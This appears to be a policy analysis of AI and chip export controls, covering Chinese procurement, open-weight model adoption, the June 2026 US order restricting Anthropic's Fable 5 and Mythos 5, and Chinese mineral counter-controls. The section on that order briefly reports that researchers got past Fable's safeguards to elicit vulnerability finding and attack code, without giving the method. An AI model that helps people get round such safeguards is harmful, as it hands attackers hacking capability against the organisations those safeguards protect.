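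Public procurement records mostly show small purchases. In *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022) examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. In January 2024, Reuters reviewed later tenders and found that military bodies, state institutes and universities had kept buying banned Nvidia chips in small batches. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which trains engineers for the armed forces, bought six A100s.

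Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations. A mention in a tender is evidence of interest, but not that a working system followed.

These records omit secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. Some military work, such as simulating thousands of battles or searching satellite images of a whole ocean every day, also needs large computers. Even so, a control that lets hundreds of thousands of chips through cannot deny an army a few hundred. But it can reduce what the army gets from China's commercial developers by delaying or weakening their best models. The military case for the controls therefore depends mainly on holding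 back civilian companies.

### Open weights abroad

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which partly solves their problem with serving users. A foreign company that downloads Kimi or GLM supplies its own chips, often better ones than Moonshot or Zhipu can buy. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on H200s, B200s and B300s that it rented from cloud companies. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American dominance in chips and cloud computing helps Chinese models spread. The November rule on rented computing concerns Chinese customers, so it does not appear to affect, for example, a Malaysian company that serves a Chinese model to other Malaysians.

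Adoption figures are patchy, but most suggest that Chinese open models are widely used. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that Chinese models now process most of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Wing VC is an investor, and OpenRouter attracts developers looking for low prices. OpenRouter's figures also exclude most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

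Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. US partners also use Chinese models. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen as the basis for a model of Southeast Asian languages. Taiwan, South Korea and Australia have barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly because they worry about data going to China. Running the model's weights on a local server avoids that problem.

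*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that the open strategy reinforces China's industrial dominance. Third countries benefit because they can use a model a few months behind the best without asking Washington or Beijing for continued access, as long as they have chips to run it on. The coalition can still ration those chips, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that some time in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

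## The June 2026 order closing two American models to foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. Unlike the controls on chips and chipmaking tools, this order probably hurt America's allies more than it hurt China, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies.

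### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards block most requests to do this, so anyone who got past them might obtain a powerful hacking tool.

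Amazon researchers reported finding a way past some of them. Their method led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had tried without success to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, the private instrument described in the first section. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

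The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets officials block exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it against all foreigners before. Mayer Brown also points out that the department acted as if it already had a power over remote use that Congress was still considering granting through the Remote Access Security Act. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

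Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, citing the Telegraph, reports that an unnamed source put Britain's chances of special treatment at "zero". British government testers had spent weeks before the launch helping Anthropic probe the safeguards of Fable, one of the models to which Britain lost access.

The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos even though a Canadian power company could not.

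On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- prompt warning of serious bypasses and misuse;
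- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments limits what foreigners may use. The government had imposed a control based on nationality but settled for better safeguards and more information, which would have been just as useful if every customer had been American.

### A service is easier to cut off than a chip

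Someone who uses Claude sends text to a data centre and receives text back. The model stays on the data centre's machines, so the company that runs it can end all use within hours. Nvidia cannot stop customers from using a chip it has already sold. Foreign customers also cannot stockpile a service the way Chinese companies stockpiled tools and memory.

| | AI chip | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
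|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has | the chip | an account | a copy of the weights |
| What a new control can do | stop further sales | end existing use | stop new releases, but not the use of existing copies |
| Usual way round it | smuggling or renting | a false identity or a borrowed account | copying |
| Hardest thing to check | where the chip is | who is using it | who has a copy |

Blocking only foreign users is much harder. An internet address indicates roughly where a connection comes from, but not the user's citizenship. Suppose a model has 150 million foreign users and an identity check catches 99.9 percent of them. The other 150,000 would still get in, and each could be a violation.

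Many people also reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that a coding tool or sales system might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Anthropic would see only an American customer's account. Determined users can also cheat. Anthropic says Chinese developers got past its existing ban with 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used to copy Claude's answers. Suspending access for everyone stopped that kind of fraud but also shut out every honest customer.

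### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had tried a different approach in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, and it mostly exempted companies based in the United States and 18 close partners.

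That rule covered copies of the model but not its use. An Indian company could have gone on using an American model over the internet, but the developer might have needed a licence to put the weights in an Indian data centre. Copies were a sensible focus because a model's weights can fit on one or two hard drives. A thief who has them can remove the safeguards and run the model out of the developer's sight, and the government cannot get the copy back with a later order.

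The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, so the control on weights never had much effect. It would also have become outdated quickly because, according to Jared Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 fell below its threshold.

The June order, by contrast, restricted use of the models. Mayer Brown believes it was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The difference was large for allied governments because very few of their companies had wanted Claude's weights, but a great many used the service.

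### What allied governments said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the cut-off but said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode proved the need for "sovereign AI capability". Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology sovereignty at the European Commission, called it another wake-up call for Europe.

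The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer within days. The Commission said it could meanwhile use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, another American model.

At the G7 summit in France, which began three days after the order, several governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (Rose, Rinke and Payne) reports that most of these talks were with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the partners might be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron also raised the matter with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's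 *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The summit produced no agreement on access.

The United Arab Emirates made a more modest request. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design such controls, so that all of them apply similar standards. Washington had until recently treated the country mainly as a smuggling risk, and it was now close to offering to join a coalition.

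### Plans and money

Several allies announced AI projects around this time, but the order did not cause all of them. In early June, before the order, the Commission launched its technology sovereignty package, which would expand European data centres and chip production. In Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, many of which must have started well before June.

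Evidence of new spending is much thinner. The British companies have announced a plan to design a model, and the Commission's package includes a proposed law, but neither is spending. There is no public total for how much the order has led allies to spend, though earlier commitments give an idea of how far they would have to go. In 2025 Canada budgeted C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, or about US$135 million a year. Four American technology companies planned to invest almost 5,000 times that annual amount in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because Canadian companies invest too. Still, a government spending on Canada's scale can pay for a useful national model but not for a rival to Fable.

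A sovereign model would probably run on American chips too, but would still give its owner some protection, because Washington cannot switch off chips already installed. A downloaded open-weight model, usually a Chinese one, offers similar protection more cheaply.

### Access to later models

Since July, the public versions of Anthropic's models have been available to allied users again. Their access to versions with fewer safeguards and to unreleased models has been irregular.

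| Date in 2026 | Model | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 | users worldwide |
| July | Mythos 5 | Britain's AI Security Institute, for testing |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | approved partners, but not the British institute before release |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | the British institute before release |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Washington asked developers to keep them from the British institute until American officials had tested them |
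| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable for all users, Mythos for organisations that pass a verification programme |

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got access three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first partners. By then Mythos 5.1 was already out. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders who wait three months for a closed model may therefore have only one to four months to use it before attackers can download something similar.

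Anthropic has not explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared a protectionist turn among American companies. The reason for the September request is clearer, because a US official defended it as the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). At the same time, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

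None of these later restrictions needed an export control order. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, CNBC's sources said that the government would have to approve the lists of partners who get the most capable cyber models. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A company can accept a request quietly more easily than an order, but a request gives allies even less to rely on because there is no published rule and no licence to apply for.

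### Was the order justified?

Officials had a reasonable case on the evening of 12 June. They had a report that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, they could not yet tell how far the method went, and Anthropic had not agreed to pause. A mistaken shutdown would deprive customers of the model for a few weeks. If attackers had used it to break into power companies or banks, switching it off afterwards would not have undone the damage. The official quoted by Axios said the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take only weeks. Other reports described a fear that a China-linked group would exploit the bypass, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these rest on anonymous sources.

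The case weakened once people tested the method. Anthropic found that older and less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders cannot rule out that it knew of something worse.

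Nationality was a poor test, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also shut out allied hospitals and water companies that were using Mythos to repair their systems. City AM reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. Export law was probably just the quickest tool available. On this account, the harm to allies was accidental, but that is little comfort to them because it means nobody had weighed their interests.

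It is harder to judge whether the order made allies less willing to join American controls. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, compares the two episodes. Distrust lasted for years after Snowden's leaks, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. But European companies kept buying American cloud services, so the distrust did not make them independent of American providers. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country is close enough in chips and data centres to make Washington hesitate. He also expects Chinese open models to be an attractive backup for some uses.

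Allies' behaviour so far supports Leicht's view more than Kerry's. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, in late June, while the order was in force. British and American testers published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. European governments opposed the MATCH Act in November, but they had commercial and legal reasons to do so regardless of what happened to Fable.

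The order may matter more in future bargaining. The Netherlands and Japan help protect the American lead in AI through their export controls on chipmaking tools, and they benefit from that lead mainly as customers. If Washington can abruptly end their access, the lead is worth less to them and they have reason to ask for more in return for their controls. A promise of reliable access would cost the United States far less than compensating ASML for lost sales. But the promise would be worth little unless it bound the Commerce Department, which can still issue another letter like the one of 12 June.

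## China's counter-controls on minerals, chips and AI technology

China controls the supply of several scarce metals, whereas in the earlier cases the coalition controlled the scarce input and China looked for a way around the restrictions. China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, so it can impose an embargo without persuading other suppliers to join. Since 2023 it has used that power mostly in response to American tariffs and chip controls.

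### Where the metals enter chipmaking

| Material | China's share of world supply | Uses in and around chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips for radar, lasers and power supplies |
| Germanium | nearly 60% of refining | optical fibre, infrared lenses, a gas for making some chips |
| Rare earths (17 metals) | 60% of mining, about 90% of processing, 94% of magnets | magnets and coating materials in chipmaking tools |

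The gallium share comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, and the rare-earth shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). The germanium share is less reliable because it is a consultancy's estimate, quoted in Compound Semiconductor's *China suspends US export ban on Ga and Ge and Sb*. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) warns that most producers publish no figures.

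AI processors are silicon chips, so a shortage of gallium or germanium would not by itself stop TSMC from making them. It would affect the equipment around the processors, because data centres use gallium nitride chips to convert power and optical fibres containing germanium to carry data between machines. Rare earths matter more inside the chip factory, where strong magnets help lithography machines move wafers precisely and some deposition tools coat wafers by knocking atoms off a block of metal called a sputtering target. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, considers the rare-earth magnets and targets on Beijing's control list critical to advanced chipmaking.

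The quantities are tiny. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, roughly one lorry-load.

### From licences to a claim over foreign goods

In August 2023 China began requiring exporters of gallium and germanium to obtain licences and disclose who would use the metals. Officials approved most applications at first. In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* (2025) describes the ban as retaliation for the American controls on high-bandwidth memory.

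The rare-earth controls did more damage. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump's tariff increases, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some carmakers had cut or stopped production. The two governments negotiated a 90-day truce to restart exports, but on 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, as well as on processing equipment and battery materials, and for the first time claimed authority over rare-earth goods made abroad.

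That claim, in Notice 61, closely followed American law. CM Trade Law, a law firm's blog, calls it China's version of the de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The thresholds below come from the Chinese text, MOFCOM's *公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025), and the review policies come from a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

| | American controls | China's Notice 61 |
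|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | usually above 25% of value for China, any amount for some goods | from 0.1% of value |
| Foreign goods made with national technology | products of specified American technology, software or equipment | products of Chinese rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | covered if at least half owned, under a rule of September 2025 | covered if at least half owned |
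| Advanced chip factories | Chinese plants at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more | logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with 256 layers or more |
| Usual review for those factories | presumption of denial | case by case |

A foreign-made magnet assembly worth $10,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 of listed Chinese rare earths. Under the usual American threshold, the same assembly would need a licence only if it contained more than $2,500 of controlled parts. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Chinese commerce ministry defended its ownership rule as a way to stop evasion, as the United States had also argued. China would generally have refused licences for military buyers and reviewed applications for AI research with potential military uses case by case.

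Foreign companies would have had a strong reason to comply, because Beijing could cut off their next delivery. Chinese officials would also have learned from the companies' applications which foreign factories depended on which parts. But Beijing suspended the rules within weeks, so there is little evidence of how well it could have enforced them.

### The truce and what it left in force

At a meeting in South Korea at the end of October 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) reports that Washington reduced tariffs and delayed its new ownership rule for a year. In return, Beijing paused the October controls and promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl.

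The two governments described the minerals deal differently. The White House said China would issue general licences, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's notice on gallium and germanium suspended only the December 2024 ban. It did not mention the 2023 licensing rules (Hart and Funaiole, 2026, *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*).

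| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | in force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US, December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, December 2024 | in force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | in force |
| Five more rare earths, equipment and foreign-made goods, October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

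Beijing extended the suspension of the October controls on 9 November 2026, one day before it was due to end (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). It extended the suspension for gallium and germanium on 24 November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Each extension lasts only two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) says the two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal, so Beijing can still use the threat of the controls in those talks.

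### Higher prices and other routes

China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94 percent in 2025 and, despite the truce, had not recovered by the spring of 2026. The price outside China reached $1,850 a kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the Chinese price hardly moved. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, said it had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States.

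American factories nevertheless kept working. Schnebele estimates that the United States used 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, and that its imports more than doubled to 25,000 kilograms. Very little of the imported gallium came directly from China, and most came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recover it from the waste of chip factories. The import figure may count some metal twice, because companies move it between their own plants in Canada and the United States. Some Chinese suppliers also reportedly labelled gallium as another material and sent it through third countries, and a few kilograms of metal are much easier to hide than a rack of AI servers.

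The ban therefore imposed a cost on the United States but has not, so far, cut off its gallium supply. The cost was small, since a year's American consumption would come to about $35 million at the April price. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one THAAD missile defence battery needs 77 kilograms, or about $140,000 worth at that price. The ban could still cut off supply later, because most recycled gallium was originally Chinese and scrap is limited.

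Germanium imports were affected more. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, but the total germanium imported in the two forms still fell by a quarter. China's exports of the metal to all countries in the first nine months of 2025 were a fifth of their level in the same months of 2023.

Beijing has treated some rare earth buyers better than others. According to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026), China's magnet exports to Europe in November 2025 were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while those to the United States were 11 percent lower. The United States received 17 tonnes of Chinese yttrium between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls. Aircraft engine makers, who use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, reported rationing it. One month's trade may be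 unrepresentative, but the pattern suggests that a licensing system lets Beijing reward one part of the coalition while punishing another.

### Nexperia: an ally alone

The Dutch company Nexperia makes cheap, basic chips for airbags, lights and power systems. Its owner is the Chinese technology group Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. Those restrictions did not apply to Nexperia until September 2025, when the American ownership rule extended them to subsidiaries.

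By the end of that month the Dutch government had used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied acting because of American pressure, but Tan cites court documents showing that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

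China responded by stopping Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan that packages and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers could not quickly switch to other chips because each replacement has to meet strict reliability standards. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures. China eased the ban on 1 November, just after the truce, but European carmakers did not find a workaround for the shortage until January 2026.

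The Dutch government later gave up its control of Nexperia as a gesture of goodwill, but the court case continued and the company has in effect split. The Chinese business found other sources of wafers. In September 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026)). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia will seek buyers for a stake. Wingtech says these officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but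 the officials deny planning to divide the company.

The United States wrote the rule that started the dispute, the Netherlands acted partly in response to it, and European carmakers suffered much of the harm. A deal between the United States and China brought relief. Dutch officials had known the rule was coming, but the allies had no common plan for responding to Chinese retaliation.

Tan proposes that allies threaten collective retaliation in such cases. If China stopped exports of Nexperia's chips, for example, every ally would restrict exports of machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts to China. The threat might deter Beijing if Beijing believed it. But German toolmakers would have to lose Chinese customers over the ownership of a Dutch company, and China could offer any one government an exemption for staying out. Shared stocks of certified chips, or a second packaging plant in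 an allied country, would require less solidarity in a crisis.

### The draft list of AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of:

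- large models trained on sensitive national data;
- AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

It would also cover techniques for designing AI chips with stacked or closely joined parts. Huawei is trying to use such designs to make up for its lack of EUV lithography.

The draft controls the transfer of technology much more than its use. A Chinese company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology in a foreign data centre, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The Biden administration's control on model weights made a similar distinction between transfer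 and use, while the American order of June 2026 cut off use.

The United States restricts chip exports to stop a rival from catching up, while China's draft is mainly meant to keep valuable know-how and sensitive data at home. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). That claim is more plausible for this draft than for the mineral controls, because withholding Chinese models would do little harm to the United States, which has better ones.

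Third countries have more to lose. A Malaysian company could keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but the developer might need Beijing's approval before publishing the weights of the next version. The effect depends on how easily developers can get approval under the simplified licensing. The draft was not final in early December, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a separate rule requiring advance registration took effect on 16 October.

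### What retaliation changed

China's clearest success was the delay of the American ownership rule, which BIS suspended for a year within about six weeks. CSIS concludes that Chinese rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained Washington's use of its own economic weapons. The United States also eased restrictions on sales of the H20 and H200 chips during the same series of talks, though it had commercial reasons too.

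China's retaliation did not undo the main US controls. The United States kept its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory after China responded with a gallium ban. In November 2026, BIS issued its new rule on rented computing a week after Beijing extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls. China's threat seems to have worked better against a new measure that Washington could easily postpone than against established ones.

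The effect on allies is harder to separate from their other concerns. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2026 to deter it from supporting Taiwan, according to CSIS, but there is no public sign that Japan has relaxed its controls on chipmaking tools as a result. The Dutch had already objected to American pressure over ASML for legal and commercial reasons, and the Nexperia dispute also gave them reason to ask who would help if China retaliated again.

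Beijing can suspend its bans in return for a concession, an option the coalition's chip controls don't offer their target. But renewing the threat every two months also encourages buyers to find other suppliers, so frequent use will eventually weaken China's leverage.

### How fast allies can replace Chinese supply

The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) finds that the leading supplier's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025. The agency expects 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. By the cost formula in the first section, with σ at 3, losing 85 percent of supply multiplies an input's cost by 2.6, and losing 70 percent multiplies it by 1.8. Ten more years of investment would therefore weaken China's leverage without removing it.

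In the short run the cost is probably higher than the formula suggests. IEA (2026) finds that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. A refinery costs from 20 to over 150 percent more to build outside China than in it, and about 50 percent more to run. Private investors also know that China could lift its controls and undercut them, so the US government has guaranteed some producers a minimum price.

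| Input | Supply outside China |
|---|---|
| Gallium | new plants at full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest |
| Dysprosium | commercial production in Malaysia since May 2025 |
| Other heavy rare earths | a Brazilian mine hopes to raise output by the end of 2027 |
| Rare-earth magnets | planned plants would match only a third of expected mine output outside China by 2035 |

Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supplies could take many years. Since 2011 Japan has invested in rare-earth projects abroad, including $250 million in the Australian company Lynas, but it took until 2025 for Lynas to become the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. Chinese supplies were cheap for much of that period, so a more urgent effort could move faster. Magnet production is likely to take longest to replace. For one process that improves magnets' performance,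 the IEA found just one equipment supplier outside China, and its prices were reportedly more than ten times those of Chinese suppliers.

Even so, Chinese rare earths are easier to replace than EUV lithography. The chemistry is well known, several countries have ore, and the IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Users can also bear higher prices, since tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car.

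### Stockpiles and Pax Silica

Stockpiles can cover demand in the years before new plants open. The IEA estimates that stockpiling eleven high-risk materials would cost all countries outside the dominant supplier a combined net total of less than $900 million a year. The United States announced a far larger programme, the $12 billion Project Vault, in February 2026, but its purchases could push prices up further because some metals are already scarce. Beijing can also limit foreign stockpiling by refusing export licences, whereas Chinese companies could buy chipmaking tools freely for months before allied controls took effect.

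Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, is the broadest joint response. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. India joined in February 2026, and the European Union and several European governments joined in June. The membership is useful because it combines buyers, refiners and states with ore, a mix that the coalition on chipmaking tools does not need. Rosete (2026) reports in *Critical minerals policy framework linked to Pax Silica?* that a Philippine presidential order on minerals has led critics to ask whether the government is preparing to supply the group.

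Pax Silica has produced agreements and announcements, but there is no public figure for how much it has added to mineral supply. Most of the money so far has come through national programmes or bilateral deals. CSIS counts $7.3 billion of American commitments to rare-earth projects, though some are only letters of intent. Malaysia has promised not to impose bans or quotas on rare-earth exports to the United States. In June 2026 the G7 pledged to coordinate a response if anyone restricted access to critical minerals, according to Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*. Canada and Japan were also discussing a joint stockpile that month (*Canada, Japan consider critical minerals joint stockpiling in hunt for China alternatives* (2026)).

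The United States produced 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, its most in decades but only a third of what it used. Its defence manufacturers will be banned from using Chinese rare-earth magnets from 1 January 2027, and CSIS doubts that enough supply from other sources will be ready by then.
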